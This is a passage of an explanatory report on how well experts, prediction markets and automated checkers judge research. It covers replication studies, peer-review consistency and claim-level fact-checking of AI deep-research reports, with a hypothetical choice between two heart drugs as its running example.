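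The study is more discouraging about whether higher-scoring ideas turn out better, which a funder choosing between proposals needs to know. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the experiments was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement scores on AI ideas it was −0.32, so ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to score slightly lower afterwards. With so few ideas, these figures are very imprecise, and the true overall correlation for human ideas could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to almost 0.6. Noise in the scores also pulls any correlation towards zero. If only half of the variation in each set of scores reflected real differences between ideas, even a perfect relationship would show up as a correlation of 0.5.

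The outcome in this study is again a reviewer's score. Reviewers spent an average of 53 minutes per project and no doubt disagreed with each other much as other experts do. The effectiveness score is the most factual, because reviewers were judging whether the method beat established alternatives in the experiments. The novelty score is less factual, since carrying out an idea does not make it less original, yet the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point. Rival work may have appeared in the meantime, or disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original to reviewers.

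Newer models may well produce ideas that do better when tested than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That would change the comparison between AI and human ideas, but it would not show that experts had become better at predicting which ideas will work.

### Retesting published findings

Repeating a published study with new data gives a result that depends much less on reviewers' opinions. In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA began funding SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that eventually involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026. In one SCORE study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018.

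A claim counted as replicated if the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Of the 274 claims, 151 replicated, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each paper once lowers the rate to 49.3%. For another 24 claims, the new data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Small samples cannot explain most of the failures, since the typical retest had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Effects were smaller in the retests, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

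Even after a claim has been retested, people can disagree about whether it held up. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different criteria, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most generous criterion pools the old data with the new, so the original result counts as part of the evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original effect to fall within the retest's margin of error. Tyner and colleagues also warn that a replicated claim can be false, because both studies may use the same faulty measure, such as a blood marker that does not predict heart attacks.

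*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises the results of other SCORE teams, which reanalysed existing data instead of collecting more. This is closer to testing the foundation's claim that "the published analysis of that trial is sound". When researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers, they obtained exactly the published result for 54% and at least roughly the same result for 74%. For 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper each chose their own method to analyse the same data, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

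A finding that passes one of these tests often fails another. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Abatayo and colleagues found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 among the three kinds of test, though the way SCORE selected papers probably distorted one of these figures. So the foundation could not treat a successful reanalysis of A's mid-stage trial as a reliable sign that the next trial will succeed.

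### How well people forecast the retests

Two teams had asked people to predict the results. Replication Markets ran prediction markets, in which participants trade assets that pay out only if a claim replicates. If an asset that would pay $1 trades at 70 cents, the market's forecast is 70%. repliCATS collected forecasts from panels that followed the IDEA protocol.

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) scored both methods. The forecasts covered 3,000 papers, but only 37 retests were available to check them. If a forecast above 50% counts as a yes, the markets were right a median of 73% of the time and the panels 68%, with the panels' results ranging from 59% to 78%. The gap between the medians is about two claims out of 37, and each median has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The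 Center for Open Science's announcement gives higher figures, 76% for markets and 78% for panels, because it reports the best result for each method.

Both methods had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76. This means that for a randomly chosen pair of claims, one that replicated and one that did not, there was a 76% chance that the one that replicated had received the higher forecast. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The result is far better than the near-zero correlations in the study of research ideas. One possible reason is that the forecasters could see a finished study, including its sample size and the strength of its evidence, whereas the people scoring ideas had only a plan.

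Other sets of claims have given quite different results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, and survey answers 0.26. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than predicting one. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reviews earlier work in which markets classified 73% of 103 published findings correctly. But on 22 tests of whether an established theory would apply in a new setting, markets and surveys were right only half the time. For five mouse studies from cancer research, none of which replicated, experts correctly predicted whether the repeat would find a significant effect in only 30% of cases.

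A large trial of drug A is more like those 22 tests than like an exact repeat of an earlier study, because it would enrol different patients, run longer and count heart attacks instead of measuring a marker.

### Beginners against experienced judges

The COVID-19 study tested whether experience improves such forecasts. Two groups used the IDEA protocol to assess 100 claims from preprints about the pandemic. The 88 beginners were nearly all undergraduates. The 98 experienced participants were mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers, the kind of people journal editors ask to review papers. Independent teams then ran large enough retests of 29 of the claims, and 19 replicated.

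| | Beginners | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications | 0.1 | 8 |
| Quiz on statistics and research methods (out of 22) | 6.6 | 11.9 |
| Share of claims judged correctly, before discussion | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| Share of claims judged correctly, after discussion | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Average forecast after discussion | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| Correlation of forecasts with outcomes | 0.18 | 0.25 |
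| Correlation of forecasts with market prices | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The experienced group did no better than the beginners. The beginners' small lead in the table means little because it depends on the measure. When the researchers pooled each discussion group's pre-discussion estimates, the experienced groups led 69% to 59%. Neither quiz scores nor previous experience with research on research methods reliably predicted which individuals would be more accurate.

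Someone who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right on 19 of the 29 (66%), and neither group clearly beat that. Both groups' average forecasts were close to the true replication rate, but neither group's forecasts had a correlation with the outcomes that was distinguishable from zero. They had a good idea of how many claims would replicate but little idea of which ones. Similarly, an expert may correctly tell the foundation that about half of promising drugs fail in large trials and still be unable to choose between A and B.

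The last row of the table uses all 100 claims and compares the forecasts with a separate prediction market, whose traders had forecasting experience. The experienced participants agreed with the traders much more closely than the beginners did, but were no more accurate than the beginners. They may have learned in training which signs of quality other researchers look for, but not which of those signs predict replication.

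The study does not show that knowledge is useless. The experienced participants knew more about research methods, but hardly any could have known much about humour in Italy during lockdown or the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexican adults, two of the topics covered. The 29 outcomes could also have been too few to reveal a modest advantage for expertise.

### Machine forecasts

SCORE also funded three AI systems, which could have assessed thousands of papers far more cheaply than any panel. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams designed them to predict what human experts would say about a claim's replicability. The systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but could not separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. So a machine can learn to resemble experts without learning what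 makes their forecasts useful. Brian Nosek, a leader of the project, told The New York Times (2026) that the predictions contained some signal but would need to be much more accurate to be used on their own.

The three systems date from earlier in the programme. To test newer methods, the Center for Open Science ran a public competition, the Predicting Replicability Challenge. Teams received the text of each claim, information about the paper and, where available, key statistics such as the p-value (Center for Open Science, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). They could use language models or any other automated method to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The competition used the Brier score, on which lower is better and answering 50% every time earns 0.25.

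| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

These figures use each team's best set of predictions, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they somewhat overstate how well the teams did. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* still reports a large improvement between rounds, with median AUC rising from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The best models in the second round matched or beat earlier predictions about the same claims, depending on the comparison. Before the second round, the organisers released the answers from the first, which gave teams 132 more examples to learn from. New teams also joined, so the extra examples may not explain the whole improvement.

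The third round shows how such a system's predictions can get worse when the questions change. The first two rounds used claims from SCORE, of which 52% and then 55% replicated. The third used studies of health behaviour, of which 46% replicated. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the systems' predictions may have been based on the earlier rate. Claims with higher ratings still replicated more often, with 61% of the top-rated fifth replicating against 29% of the bottom-rated fifth. But the systems' highest probabilities were much too high. With only 41 claims, some of this could be chance.

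The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a target of scoring consistently below 0.20 before automated forecasts could be a practical way to evaluate research. A forecaster who always gave accurate probabilities of either 72% or 28% would score about 0.20 (0.72 × 0.28). To reach the target, a system would therefore have to sort claims into one group in which nearly three quarters replicate and another in which nearly three quarters fail.

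### Peer review and later citations

Peer review is the most common way experts judge research, and the NeurIPS conference has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 it sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on 43 (25.9%). It repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%), according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

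The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers. Because both rejected most papers, two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on only 35.1%. Cohen's kappa was therefore about 0.34, close to the rough estimate for the annotators in the ScholarQA-CS2 study. The 23.0% figure treats 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

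When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. When one committee rejected a paper or its authors withdrew it, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time. The committees agreed least on the top papers. They selected 29 and 25 for special presentation, with only three in common. Discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between them, raising the correlation between their average scores from 0.575 to 0.586.

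Committees at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, seem to disagree at similar rates, including in recent years. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR, and estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true figure may be a little higher, because the method gave 21.9% when checked against the NeurIPS experiment, which found 26.6%.

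Both experiments measure reliability. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, also examined validity by comparing the reviewers' scores with each paper's citation count seven years after the conference. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which had since appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores received more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognising strong ones.

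That fits with the committees' agreement on many rejections but almost none of the top papers. However, a correlation among accepted papers is harder to detect because their scores were all fairly high and so varied little. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality. Researchers cite papers because they are famous or convenient, and sometimes to criticise them, and a correct paper can go mostly uncited.

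If the same pattern holds for research reports, the foundation could trust its experts more when they call a report bad than when they call it excellent.

### Forecasts over ten years or more

Some questions people ask deep research systems will take ten years or longer to settle. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that often has to make long-range predictions, looked for evidence of how accurate they tend to be. It found many old forecasts but very little that anyone could learn from them.

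Some forecasts were clear enough to score. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Others were too vague, such as a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 that didn't define "reliable". Some precise forecasts were also hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one available source counted people from age 15, and the sources' figures differed substantially.

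Forecasters also rarely attached probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly if they claimed 90%. Usually nobody had recorded a simple alternative forecast at the time, such as an extension of the existing trend, to compare the results with. Without one, we can't tell whether a forecaster built up an excellent record by predicting only easy things, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years' time. Often nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

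The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics one to 25 years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and most forecasts labelled "long-term" covered three to five years. These long-term forecasts were less accurate than those for one or two years, but Open Philanthropy notes that the difference was smaller than people often suggest. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified unusually accurate forecasters, mostly asked about events one to six months away.

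In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts spanning up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with very long-range forecasts on some subjects. Both kinds of event are rare, so the result may not carry over to drug trials, which often fail.

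### When expert judgement earns trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about experts. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. In a joint paper in 2009, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions are met: the situation is regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick individual shares mostly fail the first. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people without any skill can feel sure of themselves. That is a reason for caution about Baig and colleagues' filter, which relied on researchers' stated confidence.

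Most of the experts in this section had plenty of practice making judgements but rarely learned whether they were right. The COVID-19 researchers had expected experienced participants to do best because those participants had spent years judging studies and getting feedback from supervisors, colleagues and referees. But that feedback consists of other people's opinions. A reviewer who recommends a paper usually learns whether the editor agreed, but almost never whether the finding replicates. Years of such feedback could make researchers agree with each other more without making them more accurate.

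The teams in the Predicting Replicability Challenge received 132 outcomes at once, and their forecasts then improved. When the field changed in the third round, their probabilities became less accurate. We would expect both results from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, although Kahneman and Klein were writing about people rather than software.

The foundation's questions meet the conditions to different degrees. Whether A's large trial will succeed is the most promising of the slow ones, because companies have run many similar trials and define success in advance for each. But an expert sees too few results. If a cardiologist is right about 70% of trials, it takes nearly 50 results to have an 80% chance of telling that cardiologist apart from someone who tosses a coin. If five relevant trials finish each year and each takes four years, the last of those results would arrive about 13 years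 after the first prediction. By then the drugs, patients and standard treatments may have changed, along with the signs that predict success. Practising on past trials could shorten the wait, provided the cardiologist does not already know how they ended.

Experts get no feedback on judgements such as "the evidence as a whole favours A". A cardiologist could make them for thirty years, grow more confident, and never find out which were wrong. Experts also get no feedback on how they weigh a prevented heart attack against a serious bleed, and that question may have no right answer.

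Kahneman and Klein point out that the same professional can have real skill at some parts of a job and none at others. A cardiologist who prescribes similar drugs every week soon hears which patients have stopped taking them and why. The foundation therefore has good reason to listen to the cardiologist about whether patients will put up with A's side effects, even if their prediction about the large trial deserves little weight.

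## Can a report be checked claim by claim?

Most sentences in the foundation's report are claims that someone can look up today rather than predictions, such as how many patients a trial enrolled, what it found or what a drug costs. Claim-by-claim checking does this for the whole report and adds up the results. It can catch many false statements, but a report with only true statements can still recommend the wrong drug.

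### The procedure

Suppose the report contains the sentence "It lowered the blood marker by 30% and caused no more serious bleeds than placebo." A checker, which may be a person or a language model, would handle it as follows:

1. Split the sentence into claims. This one makes two, about the marker and about bleeding, and one could be true while the other is false.
2. Restore the context that each claim needs. "It" becomes "drug A", and the checker notes which trial and which dose the sentence refers to.
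3. Find evidence, either by opening the pages that the report cites or by searching the literature afresh.
4. Label each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.
5. Aggregate the labels, usually by calculating the share of claims that have support.

Two checkers can agree on every fact in a report and still give it quite different scores if one scores individual claims and the other scores whole sentences. For *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert-level research reports, people extracted 728 individual claims by hand from two reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini later found about 92% of them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) labels whole sentences instead, because splitting them into claims automatically introduces errors. Each sentence takes the worst label of anything in it, so a sentence containing three facts, each with an independent 90% chance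 of being supported, has only a 73% chance of being fully supported.

DeepFact labels a sentence supported only if sources cover every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It labels a sentence contradicted if a reliable source refutes some part and no equally strong evidence supports that part, and undecided if the evidence is missing or conflicting. It doesn't label opinions, so "we recommend A" would probably go unchecked.

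Checking claims with a new search costs much more than opening the cited pages. DeepFact's checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the full report, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and runs follow-up queries about details missing from the summaries. Running on GPT-4.1, it cost $1.16 per sentence at late-2025 prices, or about $350 for a report with 300 sentences to check. Checking ten related sentences together cut this to $0.21 each, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. DEER's checker, which reads only the sources a report cites, costs between $1 and $4 per thousand claims.

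Older checkers that compare claims with short search excerpts scored between 52.5% and 58.5% on the same DeepFact test. Roughly 59% of the test sentences were supported, so labeling every sentence "supported" would have done about as well. The evidence for a sentence in a research report is often spread across a paper, and these checkers tended to reject claims when they found no matching excerpt.

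### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures summarise how well a report's citations do their job. As *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) uses the terms, citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Here are ten claims from the foundation's report:

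| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A's mid-stage trial enrolled 412 patients | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The trial lasted 24 weeks | 1 | 1 |
| 3. A lowered the blood marker by 30% | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Placebo lowered it by 4% | 1 | 1 |
| 5. People with low levels of the marker have fewer heart attacks | 2 | 1 |
| 6. A caused no more serious bleeds than placebo | 1 | 0 |
| 7. A costs less than B | 1 | 0 |
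| 8. A's effect was 26 percentage points larger than placebo's | 0 | – |
| 9. B's mid-stage trial was smaller than A's | 0 | – |
| 10. A will prevent more heart attacks than B | 0 | – |

One of the two sources for claim 5 is about strokes. The source for claim 6 states that the trial had too few bleeds to compare the groups, and the source for claim 7 gives only A's price. Six of the nine citations support their claim, so citation precision is 6/9, or 67%. Citations fully support claims 1 to 5, so citation recall is 5/10, or 50%.

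If the system deleted the three bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 50% and the text would be no more accurate. In the 2023 study, Microsoft's Bing Chat also had much higher precision (89.5%) than recall (58.7%).

### Uncited claims

Claims 8 and 9 count against recall even though the report contains evidence for both. Claim 8 follows from claims 3 and 4 by subtraction, and the evidence for claim 9, the size of B's trial, appears with a citation ten pages earlier. Writers often leave out citations like these, and a checker that looks only at cited sentences skips such claims.

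DEER tries to link uncited claims to their sources. A language model first sorts claims into six types: claims with their own citation, claims with evidence earlier in the same section, claims with evidence in a previous section, recaps of the report's structure, statements that need no citation, and claims with no identifiable source. For each uncited claim with evidence elsewhere in the report, DEER finds the sentence the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citations.

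DEER would check claims 1 to 9 of the ten and find support for seven, giving what Han and colleagues call a claim factuality of 7/9, or 78%. Evidence coverage, the share of all claims that have a source to check, would be 9/10. Claim 10, which matters most to the foundation, has no source, so it lowers coverage but is never checked against outside evidence.

People can check claims against their cited sources quite consistently. Two evaluators independently judged whether the cited source supported each of 100 claims, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.80. The researchers in LitReview Arena, who did not have to open the sources, agreed much less often about claim support.

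The automatic version is less dependable. To save money, Han and colleagues used a setup that reads only the two most relevant excerpts from a source. It matched the evaluators on 77% of claims, fewer than if it had answered "supported" every time. It did better, at 88.5%, on claims the team had deliberately altered to be false. A low score from such a checker may therefore mean that it missed the right passage. GPT-5-mini was also much worse at sorting claims into the six types than at finding them, and a claim sorted into the wrong type may never be checked.

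### Accurate citations to wrong sources

A report can quote a page accurately and still be wrong because the page is out of date. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "Citation-Alignment Fallacy" for the mistake of treating accurate citation as evidence of truth. They use "Mirage of Synthesis" for the broader problem of fluent, well-cited writing that hides factual errors and bad reasoning. In their view, automatic evaluators miss these problems because most cannot look anything up independently, so they judge only the report and the pages it cites. DREAM gives the evaluator search tools similar to those of the system that wrote the report.

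DREAM tested whether scores detect false claims that have supporting citations. It used 15 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one plausible false one, and every claim had a citation that supported it. The 'true' claims were then replaced with false ones in increasing numbers. The citation score from an older benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, stayed the same even when every claim was false. DREAM's factuality score, which is based on a search for evidence that doesn't use the report's citations, fell roughly in line with the share of false claims. The team constructed these errors, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real reports contain them.

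Another experiment used two reports on each of ten questions, one sound and one fluently written but with planted flaws such as circular arguments. The flaws lowered DeepResearch Bench's scores by about 9% on average and DREAM's reasoning score by about 40%. DeepResearch Bench scored several of the flawed reports above the sound ones.

Citation scores were also a poor guide to accuracy in reports from three open-source systems. Smolagents Open Deep Research scored under 5 out of 100 for citations because it rarely attached a source to a claim, but it had the highest factuality score, 58. LangChain's system had the best citation score, 16, and the lowest factuality score, 45. Three systems are too few to establish a general pattern.

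### Ground truth as a process

Testing a checker requires correctly labeled claims, and researchers usually get the labels from experts. Huang and colleagues measured how reliable such labels are. They recruited doctoral students who had published in their fields, such as public health and control theory. The students wrote research questions, deep research systems answered them, and each student checked claims from the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Some of these were real sentences in which the team had inserted an error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

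They judged only 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Because 120 of those claims were false, the figure mostly reflects missed errors, and someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

Huang and colleagues then stopped treating the experts' labels as final. In their "audit-then-score" procedure, an AI checker that disagrees with a label has to submit its own verdict with evidence and a written argument. An auditor, here the same expert, compares this with the existing label and the reasons for it, and changes the label only if the challenge is stronger. The checker receives its score after these revisions. The team repeated this with three increasingly capable checkers:

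| Round | Source of challenges | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (experts alone) | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to auditing being an easier task. An expert starting from nothing has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, whereas an auditor compares two existing arguments.

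In round 1, the checker alone was right on about 73% of hidden claims. The experts ended up more accurate than either they or the checker had been alone. They did not simply defer to the AI, since they accepted a correct challenge on 22% of the claims, rejected a wrong one on 13% and were misled on 3%. Some of the later improvement may have come from the extra time, because the experts returned to the same claims in every round and no comparison group rechecked its work without AI.

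When the expert and the checker make the same error, they don't disagree, so nobody challenges it. This happened with 11% of the hidden claims in round 1, and the experts corrected none of them. The revised labels can also come to reflect the habits of the checkers that challenge them. DeepFact-Eval was tested on labels that its own challenges had helped revise, which may have raised its reported accuracy. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts review the labels again whenever updates have changed more than 5% of them.

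These checks show what the literature supports, which may differ from what is true. A careful checker in 1880 would probably have labelled the claim that the luminiferous aether exists "supported", though physicists later abandoned the idea.

### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and writing several reports. It cites code or a paper for every statement. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports without showing them the cited code or papers.

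| Type of statement | What the scientists did | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis in their own way | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 57.9% |
| All | | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that there were only 19 synthesis statements, of which 11 passed. The true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths, though the gap between synthesis and data analysis is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

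One rejected synthesis was about mice cooled into a state resembling hibernation. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one kind of membrane lipid in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ clearly from either group. Kosmos inferred that the change in fats was part of how the body adapts to cold and could help preserve its cells. The scientist did not dispute the figures but objected that such a small difference might mean nothing.

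Scientists checking synthesis statements were instructed to assume that the underlying results were correct, so 57.9% is probably too high an estimate of how often such statements are true. Suppose a synthesis depends on two data analyses that each have an 85.5% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that both analyses and the inference are right is 0.855² × 0.579, or 42%. The literature check was also lenient, because scientists could accept a statement when part of it was supported and the rest was unclear. DeepFact would have labelled such a statement undecided.

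Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also point out that the audit did not test whether Kosmos had chosen the right analyses. A report could score 100% even if Kosmos had left out the comparison that mattered.

Repeating an analysis may not reveal that its result is meaningless. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation by comparing its chosen genes with genes picked at random. One hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The correlation was −0.40 across four types of cell, but 76% of random five-gene sets produced one at least as strong. The correlation was therefore worthless as evidence, though recalculating it would have given the same number. The paper calls the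 hypothesis false, but four cell types are too few to rule it out. For another hypothesis, only 0.4% of random genes predicted a radiation response as well as the gene Kosmos had picked. The third, about relapse in prostate cancer, gave mixed results.

### How a report with no false claims can be wrong

Even if every factual sentence in the foundation's report had a source that supported it, the recommendation to fund A could still be wrong for at least three reasons.

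The report may leave studies out. Suppose it cites three small trials of older drugs that work in the same way as A. Across these trials, 30 of the 600 patients on a drug had heart attacks, compared with 45 of the 600 on placebo, so the drugs appear to prevent a third of heart attacks. The report omits a fourth trial with 3,000 patients in each group, where there were 210 heart attacks on the drug and 200 on placebo. Across all four trials, there were 240 heart attacks on the drugs and 245 on placebo, a difference of about 2%. Checking each claim would not reveal the omission, because every sentence about the three small trials is true and the report has no sentence about the fourth.

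Including the fourth trial does not help if the report weights it badly. "Three of the four trials found fewer heart attacks" is also true and easy to source, but it counts the trials equally when the fourth had five sixths of the patients. That gives almost the same false impression as leaving the fourth trial out. Scoring a report by its share of supported claims has a similar flaw, because a mistake about the length of a trial counts as much as a mistake about deaths.

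The report may also depend on an inference that none of its sources supports. One source shows that A lowers the blood marker, and another shows that people with low levels of the marker have fewer heart attacks. Neither shows that lowering the marker prevents heart attacks, since the marker may only be a sign of some other cause. If the report stated this inference, a strict checker would label it undecided, though a lenient one might accept it because both halves have a citation. If the report went straight from the two facts to "we recommend A", it would contain no sentence stating the inference for a checker to label.

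### What a completeness check can catch

A completeness check starts from a list of what a good report on the question should contain. In DEER, experts write such a list for each of 50 report topics, and another expert in the same field reviews it for omissions. For a report on a planning algorithm, the list has 12 entries and requires, among other things, an example where the algorithm fails. A language model uses the list while scoring the report on 101 rubric items. Of these, 66 assess whether required content is present and 35 assess how good it is. The items cover five of DEER's seven dimensions, including analytical soundness and fulfilment of the request, and the claim checks cover the other two.

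The five deep research systems in the DEER study scored 4.1 to 4.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the request and 6.0 to 7.2 for the integrity of their information. These systems, mostly from 2025, seem to have been better at supporting what they wrote than at covering what experts expected, though the comparison is rough because the two scores come from different methods.

DEER's experts began with exam questions that already had answers, which made it easier to know what a report needed to include. Nobody has written a list of what a report on the foundation's question should include. DREAM would have an AI agent search for current information and turn the key points into yes-or-no questions. On 20 fast-changing topics, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States, up-to-date reports scored 79 on this check. Reports limited to what was known in January 2025 scored 45, and those limited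 to January 2024 scored 22. A large drop is unsurprising because the questions came from the newer information. Ben Avraham and colleagues had people rate whether each question was relevant, clear and possible to verify, but these ratings don't show whether the list left something out.

A good list would reveal the missing fourth trial, provided its author had found that trial. If the writing system and the checking agent use the same search engine, both may miss it. When two searches are independent, their overlap gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. Suppose the report cites 40 relevant studies and a separate search finds 30, of which 24 are also in the report. The report includes 80% of the studies in the separate search, so its 40 studies are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 50, with about ten missing from the report. If the two searches share gaps, they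 will overlap too much and the report will look more complete than it is.

A reviewer can also find the unsupported inference, even if the report never states it, as long as the list includes a check for evidence that lowering the marker prevents heart attacks. But someone has to know enough about heart drugs to include that check.

Bad weighting is the hardest error to catch this way, because the report includes all the required studies. Adding an entry on whether the report took each trial's size into account would expose a count that ignores size, such as "three of the four trials". It would not settle how to weigh a small randomised trial against a large observational study, because there is no agreed rule for that.

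## How well do rubrics and automated graders reproduce an expert's verdict?

A cardiologist judging the foundation's forty-page report has to read all of it, and then all of the next one. With a rubric, the cardiologist writes down once what a good report should contain, and a language model applies that list to as many reports as the foundation likes. The scores can still differ from the cardiologist's verdict, because the list may leave something out or the model may misapply it.

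### Writing the criteria

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, is one of the largest hand-written sets of rubrics. It pairs 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 per question. One person drafted each question and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. No language model wrote any of the criteria. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question, so writing such a rubric makes little sense for a single report. Sharma and colleagues call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong scientific or technical background who are good at designing tasks. The writers worked on subjects they knew but were not specialists in each one.

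Revision makes the criteria more specific. In an example from the paper, the first draft for a question about social media gives 1 point if the report discusses "different stuff like politics". The final version gives 5 points for covering at least five areas of society, which leaves much less room for two graders to disagree.

Every criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something the report must contain, and a smaller positive weight marks something that would improve it. Negative weights are for faults, such as sweeping claims without citations, and a report loses points if it has them. The grader decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The formula is:

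score = sum of (weight × verdict) for all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

### Scoring a short report

Suppose a system answers the foundation's question in one paragraph: "We recommend A. In a 24-week trial of 412 patients, A lowered the blood marker by 30%, against 4% for placebo, and caused no more serious bleeds. People with low levels of the marker have fewer heart attacks. B's trial was smaller." An invented rubric with five criteria would score it like this:

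| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one of the drugs | +5 | Fully | 5 |
| Gives the size and main result of both drugs' trials | +5 | Partly | 2.5 |
| Discusses whether lowering the marker prevents heart attacks | +4 | Not at all | 0 |
| Compares the drugs' prices | +2 | Not at all | 0 |
| Implies that a drug is safe when its trial had too few bleeds to tell | −4 | Fully | −4 |

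The points add up to 3.5 and the positive weights to 16, so the score is 22%. Without partial credit, the second criterion would earn nothing and the score would drop to 6%. Partial credit can also lower a score, because a report that partly commits a fault loses half of that fault's weight.

The formula has no pass mark. If the system corrected everything except the missing discussion of the marker, the report would score 12/16, or 75%, although its whole recommendation depends on that point. A weight of 4 is supposed to mean that a report is fundamentally flawed without the item. The average ResearchRubrics question has about 26 criteria, so a single serious omission usually lowers the score even less. The foundation would do better to check missed mandatory criteria separately than to rely on the total.

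### What the 2025 systems missed

Google's Gemini deep research system scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%. These were the products available in 2025, and later versions may do better.

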